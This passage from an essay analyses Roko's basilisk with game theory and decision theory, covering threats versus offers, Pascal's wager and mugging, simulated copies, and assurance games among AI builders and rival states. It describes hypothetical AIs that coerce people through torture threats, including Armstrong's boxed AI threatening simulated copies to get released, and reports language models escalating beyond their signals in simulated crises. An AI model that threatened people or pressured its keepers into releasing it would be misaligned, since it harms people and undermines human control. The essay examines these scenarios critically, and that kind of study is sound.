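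Yudkowsky and Soares expected readers to resist this conclusion, and they admit that it is odd. They allow that enough odd conclusions might be evidence that the theory will do badly in some fair problem nobody has thought of yet. A problem is fair if its outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, and they defend the theory by arguing that its followers end up richer in every fair problem they know of. They also deny that their agents are deluded about controlling the past. A deterministic agent can take only one action, but causal decision theorists still ask it to imagine taking others. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is no more mistaken to imagine that a decision procedure had a different output.

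The critics and defenders can agree on all the calculations and still disagree, because the critics ask what is best for the person holding the letter, while the defenders ask which policy is best for everyone who might receive one. Most people would probably side with the critics if they held the letter, but with the defenders if they were designing an agent.

Functional decision theory doesn't forbid giving in to threats. An AI that enjoys retribution, for example, might punish the human for not helping even if her policy was always to refuse. Refusing would not prevent that threat, so the theory would recommend helping if the punishment was certain enough. Refusal protects people only from threats that someone makes because they expect them to work.

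It may not even do that if the AI has one rule for everybody. In the earlier example of a thousand people, two hundred help because of the threat, which leaves the AI 5,800 better off than without the policy. If one of the two hundred becomes a firm refuser, the AI loses her help and has to punish her, but it is still 5,746 better off. Her own payoff falls from −10 to −100, and the AI still has no reason to drop the policy. The policy would become unprofitable only if at least 108 of the two hundred refused.

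An AI that treated people individually would do better to exempt firm refusers, since punishing them lowers its payoff and threatening them brings no help. But it would have to tell them apart from people who didn't believe the threat or never got around to donating. If it exempted all three groups, none of whom helped, it would have nobody left to punish.

The best reply to the objection is that giving in encourages other threats. Suppose a person known to comply receives eleven separate demands for 10 that nobody would have made if she were known to refuse. She loses 110 by complying with all of them. A known refuser who faced one of these threats anyway and was punished would lose 100. Nobody knows how many such demands to expect from future AIs, so this reply doesn't prove that refusing is always better, but comparing 10 with 100 leaves out the further demands that complying can encourage.

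### A race to commit

If the first side to commit wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, discusses agents he calls consequentialists, who don't care about historical facts, such as whether their present options are the result of someone's malicious behaviour. They would respond to an extortionist's threat as they would to a storm. Since they give in to anyone who has already made a binding threat, they want to make their own commitments as early as possible.

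Agents in a hurry may commit themselves before they understand the situation, which could be disastrous. *The Commitment Races problem* calls its own claims strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, but a note from September 2020 ranks the problem among the most important things to think about.

Miller and colleagues give a small example of how such a race can end. Two agents must divide $100, and both get nothing if they cannot agree. An agent that has made itself unable to bear getting less than $80 will probably get $80 from a flexible opponent. If both have done this, they get nothing, although either would have been better off accepting $20.

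Refusing blackmail can lead to the same kind of deadlock. If the human commits to refusing because she expects the AI to give way, and the AI commits to punishing because it expects her to give way, they end up with −100 and −5. Either commitment would have won if the other side had taken it into account.

The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent could easily resist this kind of influence by committing before it simulated the other agent. The human could easily follow this advice, since she cannot simulate a superintelligence anyway. But in April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and retreated to the narrower claim that, if both sides have committed themselves and their demands overlap a little, the post's solution might still keep the overlap from turning into a disaster.

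That could help two agents who each insist on $51 out of $100, but it is harder to see how it would help in the threat game, where the AI demands the human's help and she has resolved to give none.

Recent language models reasoned explicitly about commitment in the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026): Claude did so in 85 percent of its games, Gemini in 71 percent and GPT-5.2 in 62 percent. Claude built credibility by usually doing what it had signalled when the stakes were low, but at middle levels of escalation it went further than its signals 70 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 mainly gained a reputation for passivity. The models' behaviour suggests that a more capable AI would understand the value of a believable threat, but they could respond to their opponents over many turns, whereas Roko's AI could not.

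### Telling a threat from an offer

To follow Yudkowsky's rule, the human has to know which proposals are threats. Miller and colleagues doubt that an AI could easily write this distinction into its goals. An opponent who insists on at least $80 out of $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but a player who asks for $50 does not, nor does a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. All three will withhold something unless they get what they ask for. An AI that refused every such demand could not buy a coffee or pay some of its enemies to become allies.

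A natural way to distinguish threats from offers is to compare each proposal with a **baseline**, which is what would have happened if the two sides had never dealt with each other. A proposal is a threat if declining it leaves a person worse off than the baseline. It is an offer if declining leaves her at the baseline and accepting makes her better off.

But the two sides may disagree about the baseline, which is what the AI would otherwise have done. The earlier AI gives a benefit worth 20 only to people who helped. If it would otherwise have given nothing, this is an offer, and she loses out by refusing it. But a benevolent AI might otherwise have given the benefit to everyone, in which case it is threatening to withhold 20 from people who don't help, and her refusal policy requires her not to help. Her payoffs are the same in both cases, so she cannot tell from them whether to treat it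 as an offer or a threat.

Torture is easier to classify. Roko's AI lowers its own payoff by punishing people, and would have no reason to punish them if nobody could respond to the threat. Its punishment is therefore a threat by any reasonable baseline. The classification would be less clear for an AI that wanted to hurt everyone anyway. If it spared the people who had helped it, it would be making them an offer.

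Even if both sides agree on a baseline, they still have to settle how to share the gains from a trade. If the AI paid the human 30 for her help, each would come out 20 ahead. But if she commits to accepting no less than 45 and the AI commits to paying no more than 15, they make no deal and both gain 0. Each might think it was resisting extortion.

### Whether a person can bind herself

An AI may be able to commit itself to a threat by rewriting its program, but a person who resolves to refuse can lose her nerve. Her refusal deters the AI only if she is very likely to stick to it. She could put her money in a trust and instruct the trustee never to give it to the project, though most people would find this excessive when nobody has made a threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a similar incentive to delegate decisions to AI agents, since some commitments are credible only if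 no human can intervene.

The human probably doesn't need anything so elaborate. She can refuse by doing nothing, and once the time for helping has passed, she can't change her mind. She also faces no extortionist with a deadline. The pressure on her comes from trying to work out what the AI might do, and she can stop trying.

The policy also doesn't require her to oppose the AI. If she thinks it would do a great deal of good, she can support it for that reason, as she would have if she had never heard of the basilisk, as long as the threat isn't one of her reasons. She can ignore the threat without being able to prove it to anyone, but an AI that couldn't tell whether she had ignored it would have no reason to treat her differently from anyone else who didn't help.

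## Whether to help when the threat is uncertain

A person deciding today does not know whether a superintelligence will ever exist or whether it would punish anyone. Let *q* now be the probability that an AI will punish her if she does not help but will spare her if she does. Since helping lowers her payoff by 10 and punishment lowers it by 100, she should help only if *q* is above 0.1.

For *q* to be that high, several things must all be likely. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone builds a superintelligence able to punish people like her, and a 1 percent chance that it has the threat policy, which it seems to have no motive to adopt. She gives it a 50 percent chance of finding out that she knew about it and did nothing, a 20 percent chance that the punishment would reach her rather than a replica, and an 80 percent chance that her help would have satisfied it. Then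 *q* is 0.0004, which is 250 times too small. These figures are invented, but even if she put all five at 60 percent, *q* would be just under 0.08, which is still too low.

The only probability in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* is the chance that the AI comes into existence, so a reader who used her own estimate of that chance in the formula would greatly overstate her risk of punishment.

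### From a threshold to a wager

If punishment lowers her payoff by a billion instead of 100, the threshold falls to one in a hundred million. With *q* at 0.0004 she should now help, and she should still help if she decides her estimate was ten thousand times too high.

Pascal's wager is the extreme case of this. Pascal argued that someone unsure about God should live as a believer, because she could gain an infinitely happy life and can lose only finite pleasures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God* distinguishes three arguments for this. In one of them, the argument from dominating expectations, any nonzero probability that God exists is enough, because an infinite gain multiplied by that probability is still infinite.

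One published payoff table for the basilisk gives minus infinity to a person who knows about the AI and does not contribute. With the running example's numbers in the other cells, it looks like this:

| | The AI comes to exist | The AI never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Human helps** | −10 | −10 |
| **Human knows and does not help** | −∞ | 0 |

The size of *q* no longer matters, as long as it isn't zero. She should help even if the chance is one in a trillion and the AI asks for everything she owns.

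However, the table assumes that helping is certain to save her. If there is any chance that the AI would punish a helper by mistake, perhaps because it lost the record of her donation, then helping also has an expected payoff of minus infinity. So does tossing a coin and helping only if it lands heads. All her options are then equally bad, so the infinite penalty doesn't make helping the obvious choice, as it was meant to. The Internet Encyclopedia lists the objection to Pascal that infinite values make nonsense of decision theory, and the same objection applies to the basilisk.

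Philosophy Now's *Pascals Artificial Intelligence Wager* lists the most prominent objections to the original wager, and not all of them apply to the basilisk. The objection that people cannot make themselves believe something just because the belief would benefit them does not apply, since a donation is just as useful to the AI if the donor thinks the story is nonsense. The objection that believing in God for the expected benefit is morally wrong is stronger for the basilisk, because the donor would be helping to build something that tortures people.

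The table also treats the AI as a state of nature, like rain, instead of a player, so it gives everyone the same probability of punishment. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of threatening and punishing someone who usually gives in, but a 5 percent chance of doing so to someone who never does. A person who considers only the 20 percent figure will help, to lose 10 instead of an expected 20. A firm refuser expects to lose 5. A causal decision theorist can still use the table, since she does not think her present choice changes how the AI will treat people like her. But she should consider the AI's incentives, which the table leaves out, before choosing a value for *q*.

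### AIs with opposite demands

Diderot dismissed Pascal's wager by remarking that an imam could just as well reason this way. There may also be gods who want no worshippers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions Martin's "perverse master", a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

AIs that would punish helpers are easy to imagine. One might resent people who had funded a rival project. Another, built to stop the basilisk, might have a rule of punishing the basilisk's supporters, or might think that people who paid a torturer deserved to suffer. Roko thought that giving out of fear could make a donor a more attractive target.

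Let *r* be the probability that an AI will punish her for helping but would have spared her if she hadn't. Helping is worth −10 − 100*r* and refusing is worth −100*q*, so she should help only if *q* − *r* is above 0.1. If the two punishments differ in size, she has to multiply each probability by the size of its punishment before subtracting.

A very large punishment makes this rule much harder to apply, because nobody can estimate the behaviour of unbuilt machines as precisely as it would require. If either punishment would lower her payoff by a billion, she should help when *q* exceeds *r* by more than one in a hundred million. If *q* is 3 in a million and *r* is 2.9 in a million, helping leaves her 90 better off on average. If she has the two figures the wrong way round, helping leaves her 110 worse off on average.

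This does not prove that the two probabilities cancel out. Almost any AI with goals would be better able to pursue them if it existed sooner, so more possible AIs would welcome help than resent it. But an AI could welcome help without torturing people who didn't give any, and punishing either group would waste resources on the past. Counting the AIs one can imagine doesn't show which punishment is more likely either. In the forum thread *many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, a commenter agrees that the number of possible superintelligences is enormous but doubts that many will physically exist. The human has to compare how likely the two kinds are, and she could reasonably think *q* somewhat larger than *r*. With a punishment of 100, the gap would have to be ten percentage points to justify helping, and it is hard to see what evidence could support a gap that large.

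If both penalties are infinite, helping and refusing are each worth minus infinity, so the table doesn't show which is better. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking such ties in Pascal's wager by choosing the option more likely to bring the infinite reward. Under his rule, she should help whenever *q* is greater than *r*, however small the difference and however much she gives up by helping.

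Some defenders of Pascal reply that the possibility of rival gods still leaves a person with reason to be some kind of theist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that infinite rewards could also come from "supreme pleasure machines" that benefit everyone, whatever they believe. The equivalent for the basilisk is an AI that tortures everyone, including those who helped. If such an AI is even slightly possible, a person faces an infinite expected penalty whether or not she helps, even without considering an AI that makes the opposite demand.

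### Pascal's mugging

A wager can cause the same trouble with finite stakes, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill so many people that the number could not be written out with all the atoms in the known universe. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly false. But the stranger can always name a larger number, and if her doubts do not grow as fast as the number, she should eventually pay. Yudkowsky called this **Pascal's mugging**. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

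In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, the threatened party is an AI whose only goal is paperclips. Someone claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips throughout it unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. A probability of 10⁻¹² that the threat is credible would be enough to make the AI comply. At that probability, the human in the running example should help if the punishment is worse than ten trillion.

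Unlike Pascal's mugging, the basilisk scenario has no mugger making the threat. Whoever tells the story decides how bad the torture is, and can make it many times worse just by changing a number.

One remedy is a bounded utility function, which limits how good or bad any outcome can be. If nothing can lower the human's payoff by more than 10,000, she would help only if *q* were above 0.001, however long the torture lasts. Her estimate is 0.0004, so she would not help. But it is unclear where the bound should be. With a bound of a billion, she would help again. With a low bound, she might hardly care whether she was tortured for a thousand years or ten thousand, and few people would accept that as a description of what they want.

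The other main remedy is to lower the probability as the claimed punishment grows. If *q* is 0.0004 for a punishment of 100 and falls in inverse proportion to the punishment, her expected loss from refusing stays at 0.04. If *q* falls more slowly, a large enough punishment still makes refusing the worse choice. For example, if *q* falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the punishment, this happens once the punishment passes 6.25 million.

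Robin Hanson suggested a reason why a mugger's threat is less probable when it is made against a crowd. Few people can decide the fate of a vast number of others, so anyone who seems to have that power should doubt that they do. Yudkowsky objected that people who reasoned this way would reject such a claim even when the evidence for it was overwhelming. Hanson's argument also does not fit the basilisk very well, because the person the basilisk threatens is the one deciding.

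She does have a simpler reason to lower *q* as the threatened punishment gets worse. Longer and more elaborate tortures take more of the AI's resources, but a storyteller can describe them as easily as mild ones, so hearing of a worse punishment should not make her think it more likely. However, an AI trying to influence sceptics would have some reason to choose an enormous punishment, since a small one would not move them. That might slow the fall in *q*, but only for AIs that have a reason to threaten her.

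### What would count as helping

The human in Roko's scenario has to guess which AI will come to exist and what it would have wanted her to do, whereas Pascal could at least tell his readers to go to Mass. Roko's donors gave to the Singularity Institute, which has since become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and now campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence. The AI might therefore treat someone who donated out of fear in 2010 as having funded its opponents.

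Suppose there are five projects, each equally likely to produce the AI, and the AI will credit only help that went to its own project. If she helps one, she has a 20 percent chance of picking the right one. If she is sure that the AI would find her and could hurt her, she should help only if the chance that it will exist and have the threat policy is above 50 percent. She could instead give 10 to each project, but then she would lose 50 for certain, which is worthwhile only if that chance is above the same 50 percent.

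She also doesn't know how much is enough. Roko's post suggests two standards: giving all your disposable income, or giving more than the less generous half of donors. Under the first standard, giving 10 might be no better than giving nothing. Under the second, no fixed amount is safe, because somebody is always in the bottom half.

It is also uncertain which actions would help the AI. An AI that cared about human welfare might have wanted people to spend longer making sure it was safe, and might consider a donation that sped up its development harmful. If a person can't tell which of two actions the AI would reward, the threat gives them no reason to prefer either.

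### Punishing a copy

If she dies before the AI arrives, it cannot punish her directly, so in many retellings it creates a simulated copy of her and tortures the copy. Whether this should worry her depends partly on what makes a future person the same person as her.

On views that tie identity to a living body or brain, the copy is a different person. It may remember her childhood and have her voice, but she would not feel its pain, so torturing it would punish her no more than torturing her twin would.

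On psychological views, a future person is her if that person's memories and character continue hers in the right way. The material doesn't matter, so a good enough simulation could be her. But the AI would have to reconstruct her mind from whatever she left behind. If that is a few hundred emails and some forum posts, many different minds would fit the evidence, and the AI might torture someone who shares her opinions but isn't her.

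Some psychological views also require that a person have only one continuer at a time, because two separate people cannot both be identical to her. On these views, an AI that made a thousand copies of her to increase the punishment would not punish her at all. Derek Parfit thought such cases showed that what matters is psychological connection, which comes in degrees, rather than identity. On his view, she might have reason to care about all thousand copies.

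She can allow for this by giving the copy's suffering a weight *w* between 0 and 1 compared with her own. If she is certain that any punishment would fall on a copy, then *q* is the probability of that punishment, and she should help only if *wq* is above 0.1. If *w* is 0.5, *q* has to be above 0.2. If *w* is 0.1 or less, even a certain punishment would not make helping the better choice.

She might also care about the copy simply because someone would be in agony. But that concern for others extends to everyone else the AI would torture, so it gives her at least as strong a reason not to help build the AI.

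### Whether she might be the copy

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong described an argument on LessWrong that does not depend on whether a copy of you is you. An AI locked in a computer tells its keeper, Dave, that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. Dave says he doesn't care. The AI adds that the copies will start in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago and that only those who refuse to release it will suffer, then asks how sure he is that he is outside the computer.

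If Dave is one of the copies, he will feel the torture himself, whichever view of identity is right. The human in Roko's scenario could similarly worry that her life in the 2020s is a simulation the AI is running long afterwards to see whether she helps.

Adam Elga defends the step this argument needs in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. In his thought experiment, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone. It has made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, with exactly the same experiences, and will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely as not to be the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

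To show that the two possibilities deserve equal belief, he imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al overnight and also toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads. Al and the duplicate wake up unable to tell which of them they are. The argument has three premises:

1. Al should think heads 10 percent likely, because waking up tells him nothing about the coin.
2. If he learned that he was Al, he should still say 10 percent, because the researchers make the duplicate however the coin lands.
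3. If he learned only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, he should again say 10 percent.

Let *a* be the probability he gives to being Al. By the first two premises, the chance of heads and being Al is 0.1*a*, and the chance of tails and being the duplicate is 0.9(1 − *a*). By the third premise, the first chance is a tenth of their sum, so *a* must be one half.

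Elga supports the third premise with a case in which a coin toss decides whether only Al wakes up (heads) or only his duplicate does (tails). Whoever wakes knew in advance that someone would wake up feeling just like this, so he has learned nothing about the coin. A critic can answer that this assumes what Elga wants to prove, because if Al could put some extra trust in his memory of being Al, waking up would be evidence for heads.

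Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's usually confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone tossing a fair coin knows that the chance of heads is one half, but Dr. Evil simply lacks evidence about who he is, and it is not obvious that he should therefore assign the same precise probability. Weatherson adds that such principles tend to become incoherent in some paradoxical cases.

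Even if Elga is right, the human in Roko's scenario has much less reason than Dr. Evil to think she is a copy, because nobody reliable has told her that copies exist. Elga's principle divides belief only among people in the same possible world, and he calls it absurd to give equal belief to every situation that would feel the same. Suppose she thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that an AI will run a million copies of people in her exact position. If it does, she is almost certainly one of them, but her overall chance of being a copy is still slightly below one in a thousand. Even a billion copies would not raise it above that.

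Some philosophers would give a higher figure because they hold that a person's own existence is evidence for worlds that contain more people in her position. With a million copies, this would raise her probability from one in a thousand to about 99.9 percent. The AI's probability would then grow with the number of copies someone imagines, which makes the argument uncomfortably close to Pascal's mugging.

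Even if she were a copy, the AI would not necessarily punish her for refusing. Armstrong's AI is trying to get Dave to open the box, and the real Dave can still do so. But Roko's AI already exists if it is running the simulation, so a simulated donation would not make it exist any sooner.

Elga is not entirely comfortable with his conclusion either, because Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats that shared his experiences and would suffer if they surrendered. When the message came, he would have concluded that he was probably one of those brains and refused to surrender. The Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. A later AI that disliked blackmail could likewise run more copies of the human than the basilisk did, and punish the ones who helped.

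## The dilemma among the people who could build the AI

Some people see a Prisoner's Dilemma among the humans who could build the AI. If everyone who knew of the basilisk did nothing, there would be no AI to punish them. But one person's refusal cannot stop the others from building it, so each person helps for fear that the others will.

In this game, people cooperate with one another by not helping to build the AI, and defect by helping. The labels are reversed in the game between a human and the AI, where the human cooperates by helping.

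### Ten people and one AI

Suppose ten people know of the basilisk, and that the AI will exist if at least six of them help. Helping lowers a person's payoff by 10, as before. If the AI exists, it lowers the payoff of everyone who abstained by 100. Each person's payoff depends on how many of the other nine help.

| Helpers among the other nine | She helps | She abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | −10 | 0 |
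| 6 to 9 | −10 | −100 |

If exactly five others help, her choice decides whether the AI exists. She still does better by abstaining, because then there is no AI to punish her.

This is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a person who expects the other nine to abstain would only waste 10 by helping. In the standard notation, her payoffs are R = 0 if all ten abstain, T = −10 if she alone helps, P = −10 if all ten help and S = −100 if she alone abstains. A Prisoner's Dilemma requires T to be greater than R, but here it is smaller.

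There are two Nash equilibria, one where everyone abstains and one where everyone helps. No outcome in between is stable. If six people help, any of them can stop the AI by dropping out, and saves herself 10. If seven or more help, those still abstaining want to join them. This is an **assurance game**, in which one of the two equilibria is better for everybody and each player's best choice depends on what she expects the others to do. It is also called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. The 2022 forum answer about a dilemma among humans fits this game well, because if people have a motive to contribute only once some others start building, helping is not a dominant choice.

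The danger comes from what people expect of one another. Suppose one of the ten people thinks that each of the other nine will help with the same probability, independently of the rest. She should help if the chance that six or more of them do so is above 10 percent, which it is once the probability for each person passes about 40 percent. If all ten put that probability at 45 percent, each thinks there is only a 17 percent chance that the others will build the AI without her. Because this is still above 10 percent, all ten help and the AI is built.

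A worse punishment makes this more likely. If the punishment lowered her payoff by 1,000, she should help once she thought the others were more than about 25 percent likely to help.

All this assumes that the AI would certainly punish anyone who abstained. If the ten people think the chance of punishment is below 10 percent, each does better to abstain even when the other nine help, so the bad equilibrium in which everyone helps disappears. The doubts about the AI's motive are therefore a reason for a group to abstain, as well as for a single person.

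The ten also don't all have to trust each other. Any five who can rely on one another to abstain are safe, because the remaining five cannot build the AI. But the number who must abstain depends heavily on how many people are needed to build it. If two were enough, nine would have to abstain, and if one could build it alone, all ten would.

### When building pays

To be in a true dilemma, these people need a reason to help that doesn't depend on what the others do, such as money. Suppose each helper receives 15 in pay, standing or other rewards but loses 10 by helping, which leaves her 5 ahead. Each helper also makes a dangerous AI a little more likely, which lowers each of the ten people's expected payoff by 2, including her own. Nobody expects the AI to punish anyone for not helping.

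Helping now leaves her 3 better off whatever the others do, so it is her dominant choice. But if all ten help, each gets 5 − 20 = −15, and if they all abstain, each gets 0. A lone helper gets 3 and a lone abstainer gets −18, so the payoffs are in the order a prisoner's dilemma requires (3 > 0 > −15 > −18).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions for a many-person Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a 1992 paper by Molander. Everyone's payoff must rise with the number of cooperators, defecting must always bring a higher payoff than cooperating, and the group's total must rise whenever somebody switches to cooperating. The example meets all three. When a helper decides to abstain, she loses 3 and the other nine gain 2 each, so the group gains 15.

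More generally, the group faces a dilemma when a helper's private gain is greater than the harm she does to herself but smaller than the harm she does to the whole group. Here the gain is 5, the harm to herself is 2, and the harm to the group is 20. With only two people, the harm to the group would be 4, so each would end up 1 ahead if both helped.

People could face this dilemma even with an AI that would never hurt anyone on purpose. A threat like the basilisk's would only give them another reason to do what they were already doing.

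The harm might not grow so evenly. Suppose it occurs only if at least six people help, and then lowers everyone's payoff by 20. Everyone helping is still an equilibrium, but there are now also equilibria in which exactly five people help. Each of the five would lose 5 by stopping, and anyone who became the sixth would gain 5 but lose 20.

The encyclopedia describes a similar voting game, in which supporters of a candidate would each rather stay at home. A supporter may reason that her vote is futile if few others vote and unnecessary if many do. Someone considering abstaining from the AI project can reason in the same way. Abstaining is better only if there is more than a 25 percent chance that exactly five others will help. If each of the other nine helps independently with the same probability, that chance never rises above about 26 percent, so the person deciding will nearly always help.

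Besides money, a longer life is another possible private reward. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, points out that a superintelligence built soon could save an individual decision-maker from dying of old age. The teacher replies that most people in government don't take this into account, but that the heads of AI companies might. However, longer life adds to the temptation to help only if the AI gives it only to helpers. If everybody would get it, it reduces the expected harm from building the AI, and a large enough benefit would remove the dilemma.

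### A reward from the AI itself

The comment on *Roko's basilisk* about a "grey" AI that both rewards and tortures was wrong that one human and the AI face a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it seems more plausible that ten humans would face one with each other.

Suppose, then, that the AI exists if at least six of the ten people help, and that it gives each helper a reward worth 20 and punishes the rest. A helper gets 10 if the AI exists and −10 if it doesn't. Someone who expects the other nine to abstain loses 10 by helping, because an AI that doesn't exist can't reward her. So this is another assurance game, but now the better equilibrium is for everyone to help.

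If the AI's existence also did everybody 30 worth of harm, they would again prefer that everyone abstained. But a lone helper would still lose 10, so helping would still not be the dominant strategy. To create a dilemma, the reward has to reach her even if the project fails, as a company's wages would but a reward from the finished AI would not.

### Treating the AI as inevitable

In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko argues that the basilisk is basically a trick to make people give up on deciding anything together. It projects fixed conclusions about what humans are like into the future and gets people to react to that future before it arrives. He sees the same trick in AI workers who warn that AI could kill everyone but keep building it. He thinks they want people to stop asking whether to build it and ask only how.

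This is a good point about the assurance game. The payoff table for one human and one AI was based on the assumption that other people would build the AI if she did not. Each of the ten could assume the same about the other nine. If they all did, they would all help, and the assumption would come true only because they had made it. The opposite assumption would also have come true if they had all made it.

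It explains less about people who have private rewards for building. In the true dilemma, a person gains 3 by helping even if she is certain that nobody else will. So AI workers who stay in their jobs may not believe that the technology is inevitable, and Burneko offers little evidence about what they believe. One of the two Anthropic engineers whose warnings prompted his article had resigned.

People also describe the competition between companies and countries as inevitable, though it doesn't require anyone to fear a basilisk. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, and Hunter Ash, who wrote in 2026 that "there is no pause button". The post responds with a simple model in which two sides can each build or pause. The payoffs are 0 if neither builds, and otherwise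 depend on who wins and whether the winner keeps control of its AI.

Suppose winning safely is worth 10, losing to a rival that wins safely is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −90 to both sides. Let *p* be the chance that the winner loses control. Building alone is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* = 10 − 100*p*, compared with 0 if both pause. If *p* is below 10 percent, each side would rather build when the other pauses, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *p* is above 10 percent, each would rather pause when the other does, so it is an assurance game.

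The post correctly points out that this threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race. But the worse losing is, the more each side has to trust the other before it pauses. If *p* is 20 percent, a side should pause when it thinks the other is more than 44 percent likely to. If losing were worth −100 instead of −10, that figure would rise to 81 percent. Aschenbrenner may therefore be right that such an agreement would be fragile, even if the race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

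The two sides may also be in different positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading and a trailing state, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Depending on how much worse a catastrophe is than losing the race, both states race, both pause, or each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. In another case, the leader pauses but the trailing state keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. The ten people in the example all have the same payoffs, so none of them has this reason to keep going.

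### Assurance and enforcement

People in an assurance game need good evidence about what the others will do, so in the basilisk version it helps if people abstain visibly. Someone who sees four others firmly abstaining knows she can safely join them, because five people are enough to stop the AI.

Even talking can help, although it didn't help Ann and Ben, because each could gain by breaking their word. Someone who secretly plans to help build the basilisk gets −10 whatever the others do, so she gains nothing by persuading them to abstain. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between the United States and China would be an assurance game, and suggests a conditional commitment, in which one side binds itself to hold back if the other does.

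States have more reason to lie than the ten people do. With *p* at 20 percent and the original payoffs, a state that builds gets −10 if its rival pauses and −18 if its rival builds too, so it would like its rival to pause while it builds in secret. The forum post says that a treaty would not strictly need enforcement once each side was sure of the other, but that verification would be hard. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that leaders who expected to die from superintelligence would sincerely keep a treaty. It also calls for enforcement, because some governments might not understand the danger. A government that thought the risk was 5 percent would still be in a Prisoner's Dilemma by its own estimate.

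In a true dilemma, trust is not enough, because a person who can see that the other nine are abstaining still gains 3 by helping. Her payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty of more than 3 for helping or a cut in what builders earn. All ten would have reason to agree to an enforceable penalty, because each would get 0 instead of −15 and nobody would incur the penalty. Clemson News' *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* makes a similar case for regulation, on the grounds that AI's dangers affect everyone, including people who don't use it.

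A penalty might not be enough if the ten also believed in the basilisk. With a penalty of 4, helping would leave each of them 1 worse off, but a person who expected at least six others to help would still help to avoid losing 100. The penalty would turn their dilemma into an assurance game, and they would still have to convince one another that enough of them would abstain.
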